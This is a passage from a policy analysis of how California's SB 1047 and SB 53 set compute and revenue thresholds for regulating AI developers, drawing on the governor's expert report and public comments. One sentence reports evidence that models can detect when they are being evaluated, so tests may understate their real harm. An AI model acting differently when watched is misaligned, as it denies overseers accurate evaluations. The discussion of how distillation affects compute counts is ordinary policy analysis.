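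The clause was also hard to apply because developers had to compare their plans with a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and by July 2024 no company had officially reported such a model.

An earlier version of SB 1047 also covered small general models that matched large ones on benchmarks. The Legislature removed that provision, probably to reassure small developers, and Newsom then criticized the bill for omitting small models. The provision would have answered part of his complaint, but it would have missed narrow scientific models, whose abilities do not show up in general benchmarks.

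### What the agency could have changed

The committee's June amendments restored some flexibility in another form by requiring a regulator to reset the compute figures every year, taking account of technical developments, the scientific literature and accepted standards. Pistillo and colleagues still name the Frontier Model Division as that regulator, but the final text names the Government Operations Agency. Arnold and Bernardo mistakenly told the governor's experts that, apart from an inflation adjustment, a power to update was "notably absent" from the final bill. The enrolled text from the California Legislature contains the power, and both *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* and Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, describe it.

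The agency could have changed only the two compute figures, not the dollar amounts. If it had not acted by January 2027, the original figures would have stayed in force until it did. It also could not have dropped the rule that a model had to meet both the compute and cost conditions, so a separate, lower compute threshold for cheaply trained biological models would have had no effect.

The agency's power to change the compute threshold was also weaker than it looked for general models, because combining the compute and cost tests made it much easier to narrow the law's coverage than to widen it. On the assumptions of the worked example, $100 million bought about 7.2 × 10^25 operations in 2024, so lowering the threshold below that would have covered no additional models. By January 2027, if computing prices kept falling at the estimated rate, $100 million would have bought about 1.55 × 10^26.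 Lowering the threshold would then have had no effect, and only raising it past 1.55 × 10^26 would have changed the law's coverage, by releasing some developers. If prices had fallen more slowly or chips had been less efficient, the agency would have had some room to cover more models by lowering the threshold.

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to review such thresholds at least every couple of months. SB 1047 would have provided for yearly reviews, starting more than two years after the Legislature passed the bill.

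### The defenders' answer to the veto

Defenders of thresholds answer Newsom's point about small models by arguing that if a rule has a gap, lawmakers should add another rule. Vetoing SB 1047 left large models uncovered along with small ones. Pistillo and colleagues accept that some small models trained on biological or chemical data may be dangerous, and suggest separate thresholds for those fields. They saw no reason to lower the general threshold, because small general models had not yet posed extreme risks. Arnold and Bernardo suggest writing several definitions into one law, with lighter duties for some developers and a way for harmless models to earn an exemption.

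This reasoning is sound, but it does not address Newsom's other complaint, about the burden on harmless large models. To address it, the bill needed something like the exemption it lost in June.

The extra rules would also be harder to write than the one Newsom vetoed. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for biology. Researchers had not established how closely the ability of specialized biological tools depends on compute. These tools also need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to matter could cover many laboratories. Pistillo and colleagues add that regulators might struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological, or to decide how much should count.

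## The expert report: compute as a first filter, not the only test

The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto covered the question of which developers to regulate in "Scoping", a section of about four pages in its final report. Bommasani and colleagues accept most of the criticism of compute thresholds but still see compute as an easy way to find developers who may need closer scrutiny. They do not endorse 10^26 operations or any other number.

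The California Report on Frontier AI Policy starts from the idea that regulation should be proportionate: duties should match the risk, and developers should have the resources to carry them out. The United States and 29 other governments accepted this idea in the Bletchley Declaration, signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Proportionate rules have to sort developers into groups, usually with thresholds. The report's definition of a threshold leaves open which quantity to measure, and most of the section concerns that choice.

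The choice is hard because models differ in many ways. Dense models use all their parameters on every piece of text, while sparse ones use only a small subset, so a parameter count would greatly overstate how much computation a sparse model does. Some models handle only text, and others also handle images, audio and video. Some developers publish a model's weights, others sell access to it, and others keep it to themselves.

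### Four kinds of trigger

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible triggers into four families and illustrate each with a rule from another field.

A developer-level trigger measures the company, for example by its number of employees. US workplace-safety rules partially exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping certain injury and illness logs. A ten-person roofing company is not safer than a fifty-person one, but it has fewer people to do the paperwork. This kind of trigger therefore reflects a company's ability to comply more than the danger it creates.

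Training compute is a cost-level measure, like the money, data and energy that go into a model. The report's example of a cost-level threshold is a Clean Air Act program that requires permits for plants that emit, or could emit, at least 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year if they are in a listed category, such as chemical plants, or 250 tons if they are not. The comparison is favorable to compute, because the pollutant causes harm directly and arithmetic operations don't. But it also shows that a regulator can act on a forecast, since the program counts a plant's potential emissions as well as its actual ones.

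Model-level triggers come closest to what Newsom asked for, because they depend on what a model can do. A law could select models by their scores on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, since a model that does well might help someone carry out a cyberattack. The precedent is a US law that requires laboratories to test children's products for lead and limits it to 100 parts per million in any part that a child can reach. But AI researchers, unlike chemists testing for lead, have no agreed way to measure a model's ability to attack computers.

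An impact-level trigger is based on what happens after release. The example is again the EU's Digital Services Act, which has a threshold of 45 million monthly users. For AI, a count of commercial users could identify models on which much of the economy depends. Bommasani and colleagues add that the kind of use matters too. A model that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a place at school may affect people's lives more than a far more popular one used for entertainment.

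### Matching the trigger to the purpose of the law

By default, the group advises lawmakers to choose a trigger that matches the law's purpose. A law meant to encourage start-ups can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. A law meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability can select models by their results on tests of that ability. If lawmakers are worried about large-scale disruption, they can look at how many people use a model and for what.

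None of these examples uses training compute. Bommasani and colleagues directly connect cost with only one purpose, competition, since a law could single out models so expensive that few rivals can afford to build one. They explain that policymakers who use compute for other purposes are using it as a proxy for what a model can do, how people might misuse it or how much harm it might cause after release.

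SB 1047 was mainly about weapons and cyberattacks, so the default rule would have favored using test results. To that extent, the group agreed with Newsom that a law about danger should be based on a measure of danger, but it argued for keeping compute for practical reasons.

### Three practical tests

The group names three considerations that can justify departing from the default rule. One is determination time, the point at which someone can first know the quantity. Training compute has the advantage here because a developer can estimate it before training, whereas test results and user numbers come later. Developers who know early that a law covers them have time to prepare. Some rules, such as those on selecting training data, are also impossible to follow if a developer learns only after release that they applied.

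Measurability covers how hard the quantity is to measure and whether people agree on the method. Without agreement, a law can stall while companies and regulators argue over how to calculate the quantity.

A quantity is externally verifiable if someone other than the developer can check it. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on an earlier AI rule in New York suggesting that a law may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. If a company has published nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it is exempt or ignoring the law.

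The table compares the four families on the three tests. Eight of the twelve entries come from remarks in different parts of the group's text. The other four are marked "inferred" because the group did not rate those combinations.

| Trigger | Determination time | Measurability | External verifiability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer-level (employees, revenue) | Inferred: before training, from ordinary business records | Inferred: good, by standard accounting rules | Inferred: good where a company has audited accounts, weaker for private companies |
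| Cost-level (training compute) | Before training, as an estimate | Fairly authoritative methods exist, but distillation and synthetic data complicate the count | Possible only if outsiders can monitor the computers the developer uses |
| Model-level (risk evaluations) | After development | Weak, because it is unclear which evaluations to trust | Possible, because outsiders may be able to repeat the evaluation |
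| Impact-level (users, kinds of use) | After release | Weak, because developers may not have the data, especially for open models | Inferred: possible where one company runs the model, very hard where anyone can download it |

Compute and company size are the only triggers available before training, and of the two, only compute describes the model. The triggers most closely tied to harm become available last, which is too late for a law like SB 1047, whose duties would have begun before training. SB 53 later used compute and revenue, both of which a developer can know early.

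Compute is harder to verify than its defenders suggest. A regulator can check it only with access to records of chip use, whereas an evaluator with access to a model may be able to repeat a test. But repeating a test does not show that the result is right. The introduction to The California Report on Frontier AI Policy cites new evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so tests might underestimate the harm a model would do in actual use. The report's discussion of thresholds does not return to this problem, which affects thresholds based on test results, the kind that best fits a law about misuse.

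### The group's verdict on company size

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that generic developer-level thresholds "seem to be generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which showed that a small organization can build a highly influential and potentially risky model. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by some conventional measures, such as the number of employees. A threshold based on size could miss such companies and also catch a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

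DeepSeek is good evidence that a company's size is a poor guide to its influence, but weaker evidence about danger, because the group does not claim that DeepSeek's models caused or enabled serious harm.

The group also suggests that lawmakers exempt small companies by head count or revenue. This is consistent with its warning, which applies to "generic" thresholds, meaning customary measures of a business that ignore the specifics of the AI industry. Lawmakers can reasonably use revenue to spare a start-up some paperwork, but revenue is a poor way to identify dangerous developers. SB 53 applies its revenue test only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold, so it would not catch a company that is merely trying out AI. It could still exempt a small developer of a powerful model from the fuller duties.

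### The group's verdict on compute

Training compute "should not be used alone", according to Bommasani and colleagues. They credit it with three strengths. Fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before they build the model, and people who monitor or operate computing facilities may be able to verify it. Against these they set five defects:

1. Models for different kinds of data, such as text or images, use vastly different amounts of compute.
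2. Training methods improve so quickly that regulators may need to update a threshold very often.
3. Compute has limited power to predict risk, because it takes no account of how developers distribute a model or how widely people adopt it.
4. Developers increasingly spend compute when a model is answering questions instead of when they are training it.
5. Distillation and the large-scale use of synthetic data, meaning training data that another model has written, make it complicated to decide what to count.

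A regulator can account for better training methods by lowering the compute threshold, and for different kinds of data by setting several thresholds. No compute threshold can account for distribution and adoption, because two copies of the same model have the same training compute even if one stays in a laboratory and the other reaches a hundred million people.

With distillation, the same model can fall far below the 10^26 threshold or above it, depending on which operations the law counts. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of which come from a much larger model. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the small model's own training takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2 percent of the threshold. If the larger model has a trillion parameters, generating its trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^24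 more, which brings the total to 3.8 × 10^24. But if the larger model itself took just over 10^26 operations to train and the law counts those as well, the small model is over the threshold.

Hooker had raised the fourth defect before the veto, and newer models had since made it more pressing. Bommasani and colleagues report that much of the progress since then came from "inference scaling", which means using more computing power while a model works on a question. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 had done well on benchmarks this way.

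The group hedges its recommendation. "If" lawmakers use training compute thresholds at all, these "may function best" as an initial filter that easily screens for entities that may deserve more scrutiny. Its sources for this sentence include both Hooker's critique of compute thresholds and Heim and Koessler's defense of them. The two sides agreed on more than the dispute over SB 1047 suggested, although Hooker proposed ranking models on an index of compute and other measures.

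Some of this caution disappeared when others summarized the report. Inside Global Tech wrote that training compute thresholds may be the "most attractive option" for policymakers. The group used that phrase only to compare compute with other cost-level measures, such as dataset size and monetary cost, which are harder to compare across developers. It was not ranking compute above tests or evidence of impact. Readers who saw only the summary could have thought that the group supported using compute thresholds alone, which it had warned against.

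### Risk evaluations and observed impact

The group finds thresholds based on risk evaluations and observed impact "promising" for safety policy, but sees practical problems with both. Evaluations directly address misuse, and impact directly addresses the harms of widespread deployment, so both satisfy the default rule. But it is hard to decide which evaluations to trust. Bommasani and colleagues suggest looking to the tests that the US and UK governments' AI institutes ran before models came out, and to the safety frameworks in which companies set their own limits on dangerous abilities. Third-party auditors could help hold every company to the same standard.

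When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run copies without telling the developer. This makes the model's impact hard to measure, so someone else would have to monitor the market. The group wants governments to build the infrastructure that would make both approaches fully workable, but it does not say how long that would take.

This weakens the filter proposal. A filter is useful only if someone examines what it catches, and the group does not specify how. The obvious methods are the evaluations and impact measures that it regards as not yet ready. A legislator who followed the advice in 2025 could therefore have set a compute threshold with confidence, but would then have had to either impose duties on everyone above it or rely on tests whose reliability was still disputed.

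Duties to disclose information partly avoid this problem, because a regulator can impose them on every developer above a threshold without first knowing which models are dangerous. They also fit the group's other recommendations, which concentrate on transparency, outside assessment and reports of harmful incidents. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies already produce much of the information they would have to disclose, so the burden on a harmless developer would be fairly small. Disclosure could also supply some of the missing evidence for better triggers. The group's preference for light duties therefore makes its acceptance of a crude filter easier to defend.

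### The EU's list of alternatives

The group cites the EU's AI Act as an example of a more flexible rule. By default, the Act treats models trained with 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. But Annex XIII, as Bommasani and colleagues summarize it, also lets the regulator consider a model's parameter count, dataset size, estimated training cost or time, energy consumption, results on capability tests, and reach in the EU market. A model can count as having high reach if it has at least 10,000 registered business users, and the regulator can also consider how many registered end users it has. A scientific panel can issue alerts about models below the numerical thresholds that may pose systemic risk.

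The list includes cost-level, model-level and impact-level measures but not developer size, which fits the group's own conclusion. It also includes dataset size and monetary cost, which the group considers hard to compare across developers. That is less of a problem in a list of evidence than in a threshold, because a regulator weighing several facts about one model can allow for an unusually cheap or efficient training run, while a fixed threshold applies the same number to every model.

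With a compute threshold alone, a model below it would get no further review. The scientific panel could alert the regulator to a dangerous small model, but it would have to know about the model first, which is harder when the developer has no duty to report anything.

Flexibility also makes the law less predictable. A developer planning to use 5 × 10^24 operations to train a model knows that it will be below the EU's default threshold, but not whether the regulator will later designate the model because of its test results or popularity. The arrangement therefore does worse on determination time, the first of the group's own three tests. The group presents Annex XIII as an example of adaptability and does not discuss this drawback.

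Drawing on the European example, Bommasani and colleagues want a mechanism that can "change the metrics altogether", not just update the numbers, whatever measures lawmakers choose. SB 1047 would not have met this requirement, because its agency could have changed only the compute figures. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology must instead send recommendations to the Legislature.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. The group reports that training compute grows fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, as much as the gap between the EU's threshold and California's. This growth alone would be a reason to raise a threshold, but improvements in training methods would be a reason to lower it.

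### From draft to final

The group took comments on its March 2025 draft through an online form until April 8. It received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. None of the form's five optional questions was specifically about compute, so commenters who discussed it brought it up themselves.

Bommasani and colleagues report that some comments called compute thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly. All the comments on the subject acknowledged that compute thresholds have significant flaws. Commenters agreed much more about updating, and many stressed that thresholds must change over time. Others proposed qualitative criteria or asked how thresholds relate to "red lines", things that developers must never do.

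The group gave no names or counts for these views, in keeping with its promise on the form not to attribute or share individual responses. Readers therefore cannot tell from its summary whether the people who wanted a firmer dismissal outnumbered the defenders, or whether companies and academics took different sides.

The revision moved toward the critics. Bommasani and colleagues state that they strengthened the critique of thresholds based only on training compute and emphasized updating more. They also added mentions of distillation, more efficient training methods, and forms of impact other than the number of users, as well as material on derivative models, which other companies make by modifying an existing one. In a footnote, they advise lawmakers to consider different duties for the original developer and for whoever modifies the model. They attribute the revisions as a whole to further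 review, outside feedback and the speed of change in AI, so nobody can trace specific sentences to specific comments.

Over the same three months, the group became more worried about the models themselves and added several paragraphs of new evidence to the introduction. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI had reported in April that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The group also cited a test on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists.

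These examples all concern general models from leading companies, the developers a compute threshold is meant to identify. They support regulating those companies, but they do not show that smaller or specialized models are safe, because the group was describing recent progress at the frontier and did not set out to compare frontier models with others.

### Comments from the Institute for Law & AI

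Several of the public responses came from staff at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, and included comments on liability and insurance. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) collects these responses. Arnold and Bernardo wrote the comments on thresholds, which gave their own views and not the Institute's.

They largely agreed with the draft. They endorsed its use of thresholds, its separate treatment of foundation models, and its preference for compute, combined with other measures, over company size. But they thought it should say more about updating, which they considered perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They warned that without it, a law may soon stop covering the systems lawmakers had in mind. They also pointed out that a threshold could come to catch large models that turn out to be harmless and miss small ones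 that efficient training has made capable.

Arnold and Bernardo expected three objections to letting an agency update a law. Companies might fear sudden changes, legislators might fear that the agency would extend the law far beyond its original purpose, and the agency might lack the expertise. They proposed reviews on a fixed schedule, a competent and well-funded body to do the updating, and a clause in the law limiting what that body could change. The clause could, for example, restrict updates to "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" or to models that substantially increase a named risk.

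They also wanted the group to tell lawmakers about ways to narrow a law without moving its threshold. Lawmakers can exempt some categories, such as certain small businesses or open-source developers, or give them fewer duties. They can also let a developer apply for an exemption later, for instance if months of use show that its model has not materially contributed to the risk in question. Lawmakers would have to decide how much evidence to require, who would judge it, and whether the exemption would be permanent. A later exemption would be a more flexible version of the limited duty exemption that was removed from SB 1047 in June 2024, because it could take account of what happened after release.

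The comments defend compute more strongly than the final report does. Arnold and Bernardo granted that models perform better when they use more compute to answer, but argued that among models using the same amount, those trained with more compute tend to perform better. If they are right, the shift toward inference compute weakens the connection between training compute and ability but does not eliminate it. They called compute "an excellent initial filter" and recommended pairing it with capability evaluations, which are more directly related to risk and less likely to become outdated.

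They proposed adding four considerations to the group's three tests: how closely a trigger tracks the risk, how easily developers can evade it, how clearly a company can tell in advance whether the law covers it, and whether the trigger adapts as technology changes. By their own account, compute does well on evasion and clarity but is less adaptable than capabilities or risk, and tracks the risk less closely.

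The final report still highlights only three tests. Elsewhere it raises two of the additional considerations, listing compute's limited power to predict risk as one of its defects and calling for metrics that must be replaceable. It gives evasion much less attention. The group warns about companies deciding for themselves whether a rule applies, but does not discuss how a developer might redesign its training to stay under a threshold. That omission favors test-based triggers, which are easier to game than compute.

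The group's revisions on distillation, efficient training and updating match points in these comments, though others may have made them too. The group went at least as far as Arnold and Bernardo on updating, because it asked for replaceable metrics. But its section on thresholds leaves out their practical advice about schedules, responsible agencies and limiting clauses, so lawmakers got little guidance on how to draft the adaptable law the group called for.

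### Where the group agreed with Newsom

Newsom wrote in his veto message that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", which the California Assembly (2025) quoted in its July analysis of SB 53. The group fully agreed with this, and also agreed that cost and compute are loose proxies for risk and that a law should, where possible, measure what it is meant to prevent.

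The California Report on Frontier AI Policy did not follow Newsom in treating the choice as one between size and actual risk. In the summary of their principles, Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They accepted that lawmakers might begin with size and then look more closely. The report is therefore a better argument against SB 1047's lack of a second step than against the bill's use of a compute threshold.

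Newsom had also asked for an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. The group gave him a survey of the evidence, much of it from an international report by 96 experts. Experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming years, and Bommasani and colleagues found partial evidence for all three. It is hard to derive a threshold from such an uncertain forecast, and the group did not try. This is consistent with Hooker's earlier doubt that such an analysis could produce a precise number.

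The report only partly answers Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings. Its impact-level trigger takes account of how people use a model, including in employment, housing and health. But when commenters asked for rules on particular uses of AI, the group said these were outside its scope. It suggested that existing regulators could deal with some of the harms that a reporting system might uncover.

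The group's support for Newsom's point about smaller models is mixed. Its report uses DeepSeek as an example of a small company, not a small model. But the introduction lists Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. By the rule of thumb, a model of that size would need about 520 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, roughly thirty times as many as the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. QwQ-32B was therefore almost certainly far below California's threshold, yet the group counted it among the most capable models. This supports Newsom's point as it applies to compact general models, though being on the list is evidence of a model's ability, not of its danger.

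The group's section on thresholds does not discuss small specialized models as a class. It covers only foundation models, which the group defines as general-purpose technologies that need significant amounts of data and compute. A model built only to design proteins fits that definition poorly. The group comes closest to the subject when it notes that models for different kinds of data use very different amounts of compute, which is a reason to doubt a single threshold but gives no guidance about biology. Bommasani and colleagues explain that they concentrated on frontier models because they understood Newsom's request that way. His announcement did ask about frontier models, so the omission resulted from the request itself.

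Two existing ideas might have helped with specialized models. The Clean Air Act rule that the group used as an example sets a lower tonnage for listed industries than for the rest, and a law could similarly set a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data. Arnold and Bernardo, who acknowledged that specialized models are an exception to the rule that bigger is generally better, had suggested a limiting clause that would let a regulator cover the most advanced model in a single domain. The group did not apply either idea to specialized models, and its section on thresholds did not advise lawmakers on whether such models needed a separate threshold.

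## How SB 53 decided which models and companies it covers

The experts advised lawmakers to use training compute only as a first filter, if at all, and to keep the ability to replace it with another measure. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), Senator Wiener introduced his second bill, SB 53, on January 7, 2025, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 on May 28, three weeks before the experts published their final report. The Assembly then amended it four times, on July 8, July 17, September 2 and September 5, and those amendments settled which companies and models the law would cover. The Senate approved the amended bill 29 to 8 on September 13.

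### One large model brought in the others

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes the bill as amended on July 8. The bill then applied to any "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained, or begun training, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Once a developer qualified, its duties covered all of its foundation models, whatever their size.

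Suppose a laboratory had trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then released a small chatbot trained with a hundredth as many. SB 1047 would not have covered the chatbot, but the July 8 text of SB 53 would have required the laboratory to publish a transparency report on it at or before release and to address it in its written safety protocol.

The laboratory could leave the chatbot out of the protocol, but it had to describe how it excluded models that posed no material catastrophic risk. The bill also prohibited materially false or misleading statements about such risk, so excluding a model on a pretext would have broken the law. This worked somewhat like the limited duty exemption that the Assembly had removed from SB 1047, because the developer of a harmless model could avoid most of the burden by explaining why it was harmless.

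The July 8 text therefore partly addressed both parts of Newsom's complaint about size. It covered small general models if a large developer made them, and it offered a way to exempt harmless large models. It did not cover a small model from a company that had never trained a large one.

Business groups objected to both features. In a letter that the committee reprinted, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and other trade associations complained that the bill put the burden on developers to justify leaving a model out. They also quoted Newsom's veto message to argue that a law based on size would miss "smaller, specialized models". They asked for a focus on risk instead, but did not propose a test for identifying a risky small model. They suggested that the bill might anticipate national or international benchmarks of model capability, but these did not yet exist in a form that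 a law could use.

Chamber of Progress, another industry association, criticized the bill's "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold". The July 8 text had no such threshold, so the group may have been working from an older draft or thinking of SB 1047. Its broader objection, that a cost threshold would catch benign systems and miss risky small ones, applied equally well to the 10^26 compute threshold.

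The committee's account also mistakenly describes large developers as those with access to 10^26 operations *per second*, but the bill counted total operations. A computer that fast would do in one second what would take SB 1047's smallest "computing cluster" almost twelve days.

### A revenue test borrowed from Anthropic

To justify its threshold, the July 8 text included a legislative finding that 10^26 operations captured the current frontier and "only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". This was doubtful, because Heim and Koessler had put the computing cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024, and prices were falling. Developers also pay for salaries and failed experiments, but a company just over the threshold would not necessarily have been rich.

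The enacted law does not contain the finding. The committee seems to have dropped it at the July 16 hearing, since its amendments renumber the findings that followed. Under the same amendments, a developer counted as large only if it also had more than $100 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. This revenue condition would have been unnecessary if the compute threshold had caught only highly resourced companies.

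The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the change was meant to spare smaller start-ups and to respond to the expert group's view that compute is an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate. The committee took the $100 million figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published nine days before the hearing.

Revenue serves the first purpose but not the second, because it is an even weaker indicator than compute of how dangerous a model is. Adding a revenue condition could only remove developers from the law, so the amendment reduced the burden on harmless start-ups and any dangerous ones alike. Under the July version, a developer with revenue below $100 million had no duties at all, even if it had trained one of the most powerful models in the world.

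### What changed in September

By the time the bill returned to the same committee, its coverage looked quite different. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in a second *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on September 11, listed the amendments since July. Three of them concerned coverage:

- Foundation models below the compute threshold no longer counted.
- The revenue line for the fullest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
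- The Attorney General lost the power to redefine who was covered, and the Department of Technology would instead advise the Legislature every year.

The committee's only stated reason for the whole list was "to address opposition concerns". The committee offered no evidence that small models from large developers were safe, and it did not explain why $500 million was a better threshold than $100 million. The amendments had gone into print late the previous week, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

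The September text of SB 53 narrowed the bill for most companies, but it also created two tiers of duties, which brought some developers back in. A company with $50 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations had no duties under the July 17 amendments, but in September it became a "frontier developer" with basic duties. A company with $300 million in revenue went from the full duties to the basic ones.

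Under the text before the committee, a small company with a model above the threshold would have had to publish a basic report and notify the state of serious incidents. CalChamber and two allied groups overlooked this when they wrote to the committee in September. They objected that the bill covered powerful models "only if" a company with at least $500 million in revenue developed them, and again cited DeepSeek as a small organization with an influential model. They were right about the bill's fuller duties, but they had also opposed much of the content of those duties.

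Anthropic supported the bill. Its letter praised the exemptions for smaller companies, saying such companies were "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not face unnecessary burdens. The first reason does not support the revenue test, because that test applies only to companies that have already trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. The burden on companies with few resources is the better reason, and the one the committee had given in July.

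In July, the committee said the bill incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" from the working group. In September, after the text had changed, it said the bill incorporated "some of" the group's recommendations. Part of the difference comes from the removal of a requirement for independent audits from 2030, which had nothing to do with which models and companies the bill covered.

### The definitions in the act

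SB 53 as enacted defines which models and companies it covers through four terms, each depending on the one before, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Under SB 53, a **foundation model** must be "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". The act does not define how broad the data set or how general the output must be.

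A **frontier model** is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

A **frontier developer** is a person who has trained or begun training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use", that much computing power on it. A start-up that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and trains it further with 10^24 of its own is modifying a frontier model. But the start-up itself has used far fewer than 10^26 operations, so on a natural reading it is not a frontier developer.

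A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. The July amendments had counted only the developer's own revenue, which would have let a rich company avoid the threshold by keeping its laboratory in a subsidiary with little revenue. The revenue of an investor with a minority stake and no control would not count.

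Because the revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company enters the upper tier late. A company that earned $300 million in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026 would have only the basic duties until the start of 2027.

The tiers have very different obligations. Every frontier developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these items covers how the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

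A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing such risks. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that ignored its reporting duties would apparently not face it.

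### What the law took from the expert report

Section 22757.14 of the act, which sets out the yearly review, includes criteria close to the expert group's three practical tests of determination time, measurability and external verifiability. Paragraphs (b)(3) to (5) require the Department of Technology to consider whether a person can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, how complex it is to work this out, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. The July draft instructed the Attorney General to consider the same factors, and the Legislature kept them when it gave the job to the Department.

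The law matches the report least closely on measurability. The report considers whether experts agree on how to measure something, while the law calls only for simpler determinations. A quantity can be simple and still lack an agreed method of measurement, as with the count of operations for a model trained by distillation.

More important, the law left out the group's default rule that the trigger should match the purpose of the law. The Department's list includes the practical criteria, but none of them directly addresses how well a trigger tracks danger. The first criterion, a preference for earlier determinations, favors compute and revenue over tests of ability, because a developer can run those tests only on a model that exists. The words "or deploy" leave some room for such tests, because a developer can test a finished model before releasing it.

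The act's definitions do well on the first two of these tests, because a developer plans its compute before training and knows its revenue from the previous year. The definitions do poorly on the third. The seven-item report does not reveal how many operations the developer used, and a developer that counts itself below 10^26 does not have to file anything. An outsider who suspects that a model is over the threshold would have to estimate its compute from other evidence. The expert group had warned about this kind of self-assessment.

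The 10^26 figure came from SB 1047, not from the expert group. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in July that it matched one of the thresholds in that bill. The revenue tier did not come from the group either, and the group had cautioned lawmakers against the usual measures of company size.

The act resembles the report more in its overall structure. Compute is the first filter, and large frontier developers must then define thresholds for dangerous abilities, test their models against them, and describe what they do when a model crosses one. This second step is based on ability, as the report recommended, but the developer chooses the tests and thresholds, and the state receives summaries.

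The committee's July amendments would have made it a reportable incident when a model first reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds. The enacted definition of a critical safety incident omits this.

### Where smaller, specialized models fall

A smaller, specialized model falls outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model because it was trained with too little compute and is not general enough to be a foundation model. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^23 operations would not bring in a model that can only design proteins, because it would still not be general enough. SB 1047 did not require a model to be general, so it would have covered a protein model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. SB 53 probably would not cover the same model. The law Newsom signed is narrower on this point than the bill he vetoed, although no biological model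 anywhere near that size was known at the time.

The boundary is not entirely sharp. The maker of a model trained on proteins from across the living world could argue that its data is broad and that it has many uses, and a court might have to decide whether the model met the act's three conditions. This could have mattered under the July 8 text, which covered a large developer's foundation models at any size. The September amendments made the question almost irrelevant, because such models are far too small to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations.

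Replacing "foundation model" with "frontier model" also changed the act's definition of harm. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a frontier developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through specified kinds of incident. If a large developer's compact model helped someone release a biological weapon, the result would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, but the risk would not meet the legal definition.

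The Legislature acknowledged in finding (n) that less advanced foundation models, or those from smaller companies, could one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and that lawmakers might then have to pass another law. The finding covers only foundation models, not narrow scientific ones. The Legislature's reason for leaving these foundation models out for now, given in finding (k), was to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That does not explain why it excluded small models made by the largest companies, which could afford the paperwork.

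The July bill contained the same finding, and it would have required the Attorney General to report promptly to the Legislature with a proposal if he determined that poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The enacted review clause does not include this duty.

Section 22757.13(c)(4) encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models. Read literally, the clause has almost nothing to apply to. Three of the act's four definitions of a critical safety incident mention a frontier model, and the fourth depends on catastrophic risk, which is defined by frontier models. The Office of Emergency Services could sensibly read the clause to mean incidents of the same kind involving smaller models. Even then, it would apply only to companies that have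 also trained a frontier model.

### Four cases

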